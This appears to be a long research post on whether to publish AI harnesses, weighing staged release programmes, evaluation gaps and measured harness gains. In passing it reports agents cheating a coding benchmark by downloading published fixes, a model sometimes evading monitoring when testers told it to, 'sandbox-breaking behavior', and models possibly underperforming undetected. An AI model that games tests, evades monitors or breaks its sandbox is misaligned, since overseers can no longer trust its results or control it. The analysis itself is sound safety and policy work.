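The figures in this example are invented. Several programmers have each built the same tool, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each judges the question honestly and independently, with a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for n programmers. The last column gives the chance of publication if they publish only when most of them are in favour.

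| Programmers | Anyone may publish | Most must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

With nine programmers, publication is very likely even though each is right four times out of five. If they vote, their mistakes mostly cancel out. Real programmers read the same forums and share some errors, so the columns would be closer together.

Leake's worry about one strong builder concerns the most reckless person who receives the information, while the curse concerns the most optimistic person who could release it. Both problems get worse as the number of people grows, and a release that raises Leake's worry can still lead to the curse.

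Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position give less weight to their own judgement, talk to the others, and go along with the group. AtillaYasar did some of this by posting a draft and inviting criticism before publishing the code. Other programmers' choices are also evidence. If ten of them have built something similar and kept it private, AtillaYasar should ask what they know. If nobody else has built one, there are no other decisions to learn from and the curse doesn't apply.

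Conjecture's internal infohazard policy, which Connor Leahy and colleagues published in 2022, classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only a trusted group may know about a private one. This stops the company's most optimistic researcher from deciding alone to publish a secret. It doesn't stop an outsider who makes the same discovery from publishing it, so the policy works best for discoveries that few others are likely to make.

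### The evaluator's dilemma

People who test models for dangerous capabilities need good tools to find out what a model can do, but building those tools also lets people do more with it. Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at Conjecture, raised this problem in 2025 in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* and the discussion below it.

Many safety plans set red lines, which are levels of capability at which a company should stop or add protections. Alfour argued that if models have a lot of untapped ability, a model may already be well past a red line when a test shows that it has reached one. Looking for this untapped ability directly is also risky, because many techniques that strengthen an old model will probably work on newer ones.

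Alfour then used this argument to criticise METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Christiano's ARC Evals, and AI Village, in which models use computers to pursue long tasks while the public watches. Alfour thought that such projects either fail to find the relevant capabilities and give people unwarranted confidence, or do competitive elicitation in public, which improves AI agents and shows everyone how to improve them. Alfour would have preferred them to campaign for a pause.

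One commenter answered that METR had probably missed little of what models could do and had sped up development only slightly. On tests of fixing software bugs, a very simple harness did nearly as well as more elaborate ones. METR had worked hard on its own tests and beaten many commercial harnesses, but the gain was small compared with the gain from waiting six months for better-trained models. Alfour replied that commercial coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that METR is not in the business of building them. The commenter responded that those products aren't advertised with their scores on such tests, whereas new models are.

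That answer applies much better to short coding tasks than to other work. Another commenter thought poor elicitation caused many of the models' mistakes in AI Village, and cited an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Anthropic had blamed many of Claude's mistakes in the shop on a lack of better prompts and business tools. Others replied that models are simply worse at using a computer screen than at writing code. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the puzzle games, a year later, are a stronger reason to worry, because the harness made a large difference on a test that experts were watching closely.

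Evaluators may be able to avoid missing capabilities without building a better agent. One commenter suggested assuming that a model could do as well on messier work as it does on the tasks developers train it for most heavily, such as coding, if someone made the effort. The evaluator would report this higher figure as a cautious upper limit and publish no new technique. A critic replied that such estimates are useful but can't give strong assurance, because a model might underperform in ways that nobody recognises. It is also hard to say what coding score corresponds to a given level of skill at something like planning a fraud.

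Alfour also argues that an evaluator who calls a model safe has to be better at elicitation than today's engineers and those of the next two, five or ten years. A company can retest a closed model when a better harness appears and change what it allows, but a verdict on open weights has to hold for as long as people keep copies. One commenter noted that nobody can roll back such a release.

Another commenter proposed sharing the finding but not the method. Suppose a strange prompt could get even GPT-3 to explain how to make a new biological weapon. Policymakers would need to know this because it would affect where they set their red lines, but the prompt should stay secret. An evaluator could show it to a few officials in a closed room so they would not have to take the claim on trust. The public would still have to trust the officials, though, and if the finding became public without the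 prompt, people with bad intentions would still learn that such a prompt exists.

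## The case for telling everyone and equipping defenders first

Alfour's commenter wanted policymakers to know that a dangerous prompt existed without anyone publishing it. Some people would make this a general policy, called staged release. A developer tells everyone what a system can do but gives the system first to selected users, often the people who have to defend against it, and to others later or never. In terms of the four dates, staged release is meant to bring forward K (when a capability is widely known) and D (when defences are in place) while delaying M (when the capability is widely usable for harm).

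In the invented example from the first section, keeping the tool private led to misuse in month 14 and defences in month 18. Suppose the programmer instead publishes test results at once and gives the tool only to some defenders. Defenders and officials understand the danger by month 3. Defenders who have the tool then need four months to prepare, those without it need six, and those who must replace old equipment need twelve. Attackers may also respond to the news by building their own tool, so the table gives the exposure for two dates of misuse.

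| Defenders | D | Exposure if M = 14 | Exposure if M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the tool | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| With old equipment | 15 | 1 | 7 |

The news could bring misuse forward by up to seven months without exposing the defenders who have the tool. An organisation with old equipment is much worse off, but it would be exposed for ten months if the programmer kept quiet and for eleven after a full release. Staged release does well here because the programmer chooses suitable defenders and the tool does not leak.

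### Openness by other means

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of this position for AI models. They accepted that open release lets many outsiders look for problems, but thought developers could get much of that benefit with less risk. A developer could offer successively larger versions of a model through its own service, much as in OpenAI's iterative deployment. If it has to add many protections along the way, that suggests people would misuse an open version, because they could remove them.

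They also suggested giving vetted researchers deeper access, through a special service or as a download, although a download might leak. Members of the public could earn rewards for reporting problems. An early OpenAI trial of this kind drew more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT, but few described problems that the company's own testers had missed.

Seger and colleagues used AutoGPT, an open-source harness, to show how other people's software can give a finished model new abilities. A developer of such a tool could release it using the methods they suggested for models. For example, AtillaYasar could run the tool on a server, invite alignment researchers to use it through a website, and see what they do. This would take time and money, but the code would stay private and AtillaYasar could close accounts.

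### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that misuse can be held back only for a while. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop only a couple of years later. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs a model with a fixed level of ability, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and machines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. They want society to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread causes.

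Toner proposes instead to use the "adaptation buffer", the period when we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but they cannot yet do it. This is almost the same as warning time, M − K, except that Toner's buffer can start with a clear forecast, before any model has the capability. In that case, K comes before E and the discourse lag is negative.

Toner says developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities better, for instance through trials of how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and by delaying open releases for months or years. Neither requires publishing a tool. Much of the work to be done during the buffer, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, does not involve AI.

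Toner applies the idea of buffers only to misuse, and is much less hopeful that society could adapt to machines more capable than people. AtillaYasar and Leake were mainly arguing about extinction, so the idea addresses only part of their dispute.

Toner also worries that new techniques, which could include a good open harness, could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best closed ones. If defenders learn of a capability when it first appears in a closed model and need six months to prepare, they finish two months before open models catch up. But if someone publishes a harness that gives open models the equivalent of three months' progress, attackers get the capability after five months, a month before defenders are ready.

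Ee and Kraprayoon use "differential access" to mean shaping access so that defenders gain as large a lead over attackers as possible. This can mean promoting a tool as well as restricting it. If attackers can already get the same ability from open software, withholding the tool only hurts defenders. Under this approach, it would probably make sense to promote a writing tool like Loom and restrict a harness that finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

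### OpenAI's Daybreak

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried staged release on a large scale, mostly for cybersecurity. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, expanded it in April from a pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that OpenAI added to its Daybreak programme in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the usual filters on security work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research. Users have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work.

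The tiers differ greatly for the most sensitive requests, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). In OpenAI's own test of such requests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the normal filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model in the Red tier completed 95.0%.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get the advanced security functions first, and Daybreak Blue users later. The ordinary version went to some Daybreak organisations and, within days, to paying customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6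 Astra debuts* (2026). That version refused 91.5% of prohibited security requests in tests that tried to trick it. The rest got past the model itself, although OpenAI has other filters behind it.

OpenAI publishes a lot about the models it restricts, including test scores, the criteria for its danger levels and counts of the flaws those models have found. Some of it is unflattering. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

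Access has mostly widened. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces and promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, starting with American organisations such as water systems, power grids and local governments. By November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the users included NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI then returned to narrow access for a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered first to a limited number of Red customers.

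But a company can narrow access or change its conditions. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that from 20 November, individuals would no longer be able to connect their own software to Daybreak Blue unless they moved to a business account. OpenAI also told them that it would train its models on their Blue sessions, which can contain details of flaws nobody has fixed yet. After protests, it promised a way to opt out.

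### Anthropic's paired models

In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. In June, it offered the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports.

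The company has since released its strongest models in pairs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable blocks high-risk security tasks and most biology research, and passes those requests to an older model. Organisations can apply to use Mythos through verification programmes for security and the life sciences. The public can therefore test most of the model's abilities, but has to rely on Anthropic's account of the most dangerous ones.

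Companies with an enterprise account can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. The product scans code for flaws, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the problems. This interface tool limits what people can do with the model, which lets Anthropic offer the model to more of them.

Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in steps. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in Claude Security and that there would be a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to security teams in American public bodies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

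### What the companies do with their harnesses

The companies share harnesses much more freely than these models. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Google launched a coding agent, Gemini CLI, under the same licence in 2025 and said developers could inspect the code and check its security. Anthropic has kept Claude Code's source code closed. Since anyone with a paid account can install Claude Code, keeping the code closed probably protects Anthropic's business more than it prevents misuse.

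Evaluators also publish their tools. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released its testing framework Inspect as open source, and METR released a similar system called Vivaria. Other testers with access to the model can use these tools to repeat an evaluation instead of trusting the reported score.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists the Codex harness as part of its defence system, alongside restricted models and approved ways of working. OpenAI has also published the design of its "Defense Factory", a set of agents that find and confirm flaws and prepare tested fixes. The company controls who may use its models for sensitive work but lets almost anyone copy the software around them.

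This makes sense if the model supplies most of the dangerous ability. But users can connect Codex to other models, including open-weight ones that no company monitors. If a new harness makes those models much better at hacking, publishing it shortens the buffer that Daybreak is supposed to provide. A developer could check for this before release by running the harness with the best open-weight model and comparing the results with those from existing open harnesses. If the difference is small, publishing the code gives attackers little.

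### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access but admit that it makes developers' claims hard to verify, citing Anthropic's claims about Mythos as an example. Developers also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so saying that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it to security departments.

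Even the basic facts can be unclear. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two accounts of the model's work on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported that it had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. CyberScoop's account would be far more alarming, because some potential issues turn out to be harmless. Readers without access to the model cannot repeat the work to check which is right.

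Supporters of staged release can offer the repairs as evidence, because once a flaw has a fix, outsiders can examine both. OpenAI cites a joint report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, that covered 27 software projects and used several companies' models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of those.

This is good evidence that such models find real flaws, but it does not show how much better the restricted ones are. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the difference in access, though the extra flaws may be the hardest to find.

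Independent testing can fill some of the gap. OpenAI gave an earlier restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the British institute and its American counterpart. The British institute and METR were also among the outside groups that tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before release. But the public may learn little about what such testing involves. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2026) that Astra had gone through a "standard testing process" with the US government, but declined to say what that was.

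Seger and colleagues foresaw the related problem that a company free to choose its auditors can pick friendly ones. They proposed that auditors publish their reports or send them to a government overseer, that companies have to respond, and that governments consider making audits mandatory for potentially dangerous models.

Two further measures would reduce the need for trust. A company could embed outside evaluators and give them access to its models during training and internal use. They might then notice a capability months before the launch, which would make K earlier. They would still need a guaranteed right to report what they found, since the company could otherwise end their access or hold them to secrecy. A law could also require the company to tell the government about dangerous capabilities and serious incidents by a deadline, including incidents it would prefer to disclose late.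 Reports that stay inside government don't reach defenders such as a hospital's security staff, so someone also has to publish a version they can use.

### Who counts as a defender

Staged release also tends to favour large organisations. Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Roughly 40 firms and institutions had access at first, but most governments and central banks did not, according to a Rest of World report summarised in Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*.

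Some independent researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figures support this complaint for exploit writing, where Blue raised the share of requests completed by only half a percentage point.

The companies' best reply is that large software makers protect everyone who uses their products. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small charity benefits as soon as it updates its browsers. The later programmes also reach further than Glasswing initially did. But a water utility may run old software that it cannot easily update, and nobody at a large technology firm will test the utility's own configuration.

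Ee and Kraprayoon think access to a model is only a small part of what such organisations lack. Somebody has to turn the model into a tool that works in a hospital or a port, check that it does not disrupt anything, and help overworked staff install it. They point to an American government programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. They also warn that AI currently speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Early access could therefore leave defenders with a long list of problems and no time to fix them, moving K forward but not D.

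Open release has an advantage over restricted programmes because nobody has to apply. Charities, independent researchers and central banks can all get a free tool on the same day, but so can attackers. Open release also does not solve the shortage of staff, and a complicated harness may be of little use to the organisations that the restricted programmes leave out.

A lone programmer would find it hard to vet users. OpenAI can check identities, require hardware security keys and monitor accounts, while AtillaYasar would have to rely on knowing people personally or find an organisation willing to run the programme. Knowing people personally might be enough for a tool meant for a few dozen alignment researchers, but not for equipping the world's hospitals.

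### What a published result gives away

Announcing a result tells rivals that something is possible, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Christiano replies that officials learn more from such news than the people building models do. That is plausible for the largest companies but less so for smaller developers and criminals, who have fewer ways of finding out. A credible announcement also makes it harder for officials and the public to dismiss rumours as hype.

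How much a result reveals also depends on how detailed it is. A test score shows that a capability exists but little about how the harness works, while a sample answer can reveal part of the method. When OpenAI announced the Daybreak tiers, it showed how different models responded to a request for a program that bypasses a password store. It printed only the opening of the restricted model's answer, but that opening indicated the general approach.

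Users with restricted access can also leak information. Rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Ee and Kraprayoon consider it profoundly difficult to stop. Each additional customer slightly raises the chance that someone will distill the model or share an account, so widening access helps more defenders but also tends to bring M closer.

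## How much capability a better tool adds

Every position so far depends on how much a good tool adds to a model's capabilities. The more it adds, the greater the benefits and dangers of releasing it. If it adds very little, publishing it does little to warn the public or help attackers, and restricting it is hardly worth the effort.

Researchers usually measure how much a better harness adds by keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing only the harness. The results are hard to interpret because models behave partly at random. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged coding agent differed by up to 6 percentage points. A 3-point gain from a single run of a new harness may therefore be luck, so Liu and Han also rerun each model with nothing changed and compare that difference with the one they get from changing the harness.

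A harness can also look worse than it is when it is poorly connected to the benchmark. In another study Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Agents can also cheat. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution to the bug they were meant to fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

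### The 2023 estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the gains from many techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 55%. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to score 55%, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helps as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

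Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. An agent harness called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much to run.

These numbers are weak evidence of what a new harness would add today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of the techniques involved further training, while an interface tool doesn't train the model. Only one of their three entries for scaffolding had enough data for an estimate. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but developers have since trained models to do this unprompted.

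They also suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers add protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, because someone may later strengthen the model cheaply. The right size for the buffer depends on how much capability better tools still add.

### Coding agents in 2026

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found little sign that METR underrates models by testing them in simple harnesses, even though Claude Code and Codex have had far more engineering work than those harnesses. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measured it for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain agent loop. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. GPT-5 in Codex beat GPT-5 in METR's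 other harness, Triframe, in only 14.5% of the samples.

Liu and Han ran seven models through the harnesses Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the last of which gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software. No harness was consistently best. On 445 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model changed 26%.

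There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the large set. This is probably in part because it does not prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A newly published harness may therefore reveal a lot about one model and almost nothing about another.

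*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each vendor's harness with a neutral one on 80 private tasks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's harness and 50.0% with the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's and 54.4% with the neutral one. But for Opus, the difference depended on the type of task. With Anthropic's harness, it scored 9 points lower on work in existing codebases and almost 24 points higher on programming contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on this result.

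The harnesses differed much more in token use and cost than in score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source harnesses. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but under 10% more with others.

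If a new harness gets the same score at a tenth of the cost, an attacker can try ten times as many targets with the same money. That could make widespread misuse practical sooner without showing the public anything new about what the model can do.

### When the harness forgets

Harnesses make a much larger difference when they control what stays in a model's context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a coding agent to 20,480 tokens of context, which is very little for a long task. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent got stuck or repeated itself. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

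A stronger model shows the same effect on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, where the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and compacted long conversations instead of leaving the model to manage them through its notes. The model scored best at a different reasoning-effort setting with each harness, so the table compares the harnesses at each setting.

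| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better harness, the model did well even at the lowest settings. Its best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

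METR's 2024 guidelines call failures like these "spurious", because a small change to the harness fixes them on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. This distinction may explain why the coding results look so different. Popular coding harnesses have already fixed most of the spurious failures, and an agent that forgets something can often find it again in the files it has changed.

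The puzzle result is also weaker evidence for publishing tools than it looks, because OpenAI's widely used tools, ChatGPT and Codex, already had both settings that the test lacked. The official score understated the model's ability, but a better test could correct that without a new public tool.

ARC Prize warns against reading too much into the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A player must also remember many small discoveries over a long game, so memory probably matters more than it would in writing a short report, for example.

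A harness can also lead people to overrate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. The better model therefore still added 55 points, more than the 37 points between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%, although that second gain could not have been much larger because scores stop at 100%.

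Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is the vendor's own result, and the comparison means little unless both runs used the same games. If an independent tester confirmed it, it would be better evidence for AtillaYasar's argument, because outsiders would have used public code to show that a model could do far more than its official score suggested.

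### Small models and Claude Mythos Preview

A harness that lets a small open-weight model do the work of a restricted one would undermine staged release. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws, argued in April 2026 that much of the necessary ability was already widely available. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes AISLE's tests, which used flaws that Anthropic had presented to show what Claude Mythos Preview could do.

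AISLE asked eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess the code that contained each flaw. All eight found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

A useful tool must identify safe code as well as find flaws. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired version, AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions. All six models found the real flaw every time, but only one consistently identified the repaired code as safe. Three gave a false alarm on the repaired code in every run.

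False alarms matter far more when a model searches a whole program. If a program had 10,000 functions and five contained a flaw, a model that found all five but wrongly flagged 10% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one report in 200 would be real. A harness can help by running the code to check each suspected flaw. AISLE's test of single answers did not include this step.

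Semgrep, which also sells security software, argues in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked so precisely that the models had little left to discover. It ran its own test eight times on each of five models, three leading closed ones and two that it classed as open-source. None reliably found either flaw when given the whole file. When given only the relevant function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six.

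The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a smaller replication by the company Vidoc, which also had mixed results. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

Part of a harness's job is choosing which function to examine, and AISLE's test starts after that choice, so it leaves out some of the hardest work. AISLE acknowledges that it did not test discovery from beginning to end. Semgrep got better results when it used an ordinary program to select suspicious code before asking a model about it, which suggests that narrowing the search helps a lot. But neither company gave a small model a complete harness and a whole codebase, then compared it with Mythos on the same task.

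AISLE later pointed to the many flaws that public security advisories credit it with finding. That record is a better test of whether its system works, but it also reflects the skill of the company's staff and the various models they use, so it cannot show how much the harness adds to a small model.

### Is the overhang shrinking?

In the 2025 discussion of Alfour's post, one commenter guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what users once had to coax from models with prompts and harnesses. Alfour thought the overhang had shrunk in some ways, because people had found the easy tricks, but grown in others, because companies were racing to build new models before anyone had explored the old ones. Alfour still saw huge returns from spending an hour learning to write better prompts.

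The coding evidence mostly supports the commenter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In 2026, Liu and Han compared three finished products on the same benchmark, and most of the differences on the large set were within 5 points. Because they didn't compare a poor setup with a good one, setting their results against the earlier estimate exaggerates the change. Liu and Han also cite a test of a fixed model with 35 successive releases of one harness, in which the model's score did not improve significantly but its token use nearly doubled.

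Training may also make a model depend on a particular harness. In another study that Liu and Han cite, models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, which helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly without it. If the harness a model was trained on is already in common use, this dependence creates little overhang, but a tester who uses a different one may underestimate the model.

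The commenter accepted that models might be under-elicited on messier work, where success is harder to check and developers have less to reward. Starace's experiment seems to support this. It used GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and combining the information. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a plain loop and 84% with a harness that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but Opus gained more than Anthropic's smaller models on these tasks.

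The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a technical fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so planning may not explain the whole gap. This matters less for a decision about releasing a tool, since users would get the extra tools too. More importantly, Starace switched off the models' reasoning to save money, and a harness that makes a model plan will probably help more when the model cannot reason for long by itself. GPT-5.5 gained only about 6 points from the best harness.

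The overhang has therefore probably shrunk for coding, where developers train models heavily and can easily check the results. It is still unclear whether it has shrunk for messier tasks. GAIA only partly tests these, because each of its questions has a definite answer.

### From points to months

We can express the lag in months by asking how long it takes new models to gain as much without the tool. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. If a tool adds g points and the best models gain r points a year, then

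lag in months = 12 × g / r

Suppose the best models' scores rise by 15 points a year and a new tool adds 3 points, an invented value. Newer models would match that gain without the tool in 12 × 3 / 15, or 2.4 months. Keeping the tool private would therefore hide what the model can do for 2.4 months, and publishing it would give defenders at most that much extra notice. If the tool added 10 points, the lag would be eight months.

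This conversion assumes that progress is steady and that the tool helps with everything on the index. A harness that is worth 3 points on average may add several years' progress on one dangerous task and nothing on most others. The conversion also assumes that the yearly rise comes from models alone, although better harnesses contribute to published scores, and that people notice a new model's abilities as soon as they use it with ordinary tools. Percentage points on a single benchmark such as SWE-bench can't go straight into the formula, because they are a different unit from points on Epoch's index.

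The 2023 estimates can also be converted into time. If developers increased training compute fourfold every year, they would take log 5 / log 4 years, or about 14 months, to match a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The growth rate is again invented, and the calculation ignores better training methods, which would shorten the lag.

Tools may not be the main reason that expert discussion falls behind. *Frontier Lag* (2026) distinguishes the untapped ability in a model from the "publication elicitation gap", which is how far academic papers fall short of what the best systems can do. Starace cites an audit of 4,766 papers in which the median gap was 10.85 points on Epoch's index. At 15 points of progress a year, that is a lag of almost nine months. Much of the gap may come from limited access to the newest models and poor reporting of how researchers tested them, neither of which another open harness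 would fix.

The commenter who thought the overhang had shrunk also guessed that spending vast amounts on inference (running a model rather than training it) could reveal capabilities that would otherwise appear 6 to 12 months later. At the same 15 points a year, that is 7.5 to 15 points. The commenter based the guess on how existing methods improved with more spending, and a critic replied that there might be much more room for improvement than those methods suggested.

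If the guess is roughly right, an evaluator with a large budget could find a dangerous capability half a year early, while it was still too expensive for most attackers to use. That would warn defenders and officials earlier without making misuse practical much sooner, and the evaluator would not have to publish a tool. This approach would work less well against a government that could afford to spend as much as the evaluator.

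### Tools that a person steers

All these experiments measure models working by themselves. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, but its test did not include this. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. As a rough measure of the burden on someone watching, Vats and Golev counted the turns in which an agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command, but nobody was steering the agents.

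For tools like Loom or AtillaYasar's program, the only evidence of added capability is the impressions of a few users. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chat window or the new tool, with the same model, tasks and time limit, and have judges score the results without knowing which tool each person had used. It would also need to give people time to practice, because a complicated tool may look useless on the first day and become valuable after a month.

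## Whether withholding a tool delays it

AtillaYasar and Leake agreed that people would eventually find out what existing models can do. AtillaYasar took this as a reason to publish, while Leake wanted to use the time before then. The time a developer gains by keeping a tool private depends on what everyone else is doing.

### What would others have built anyway?

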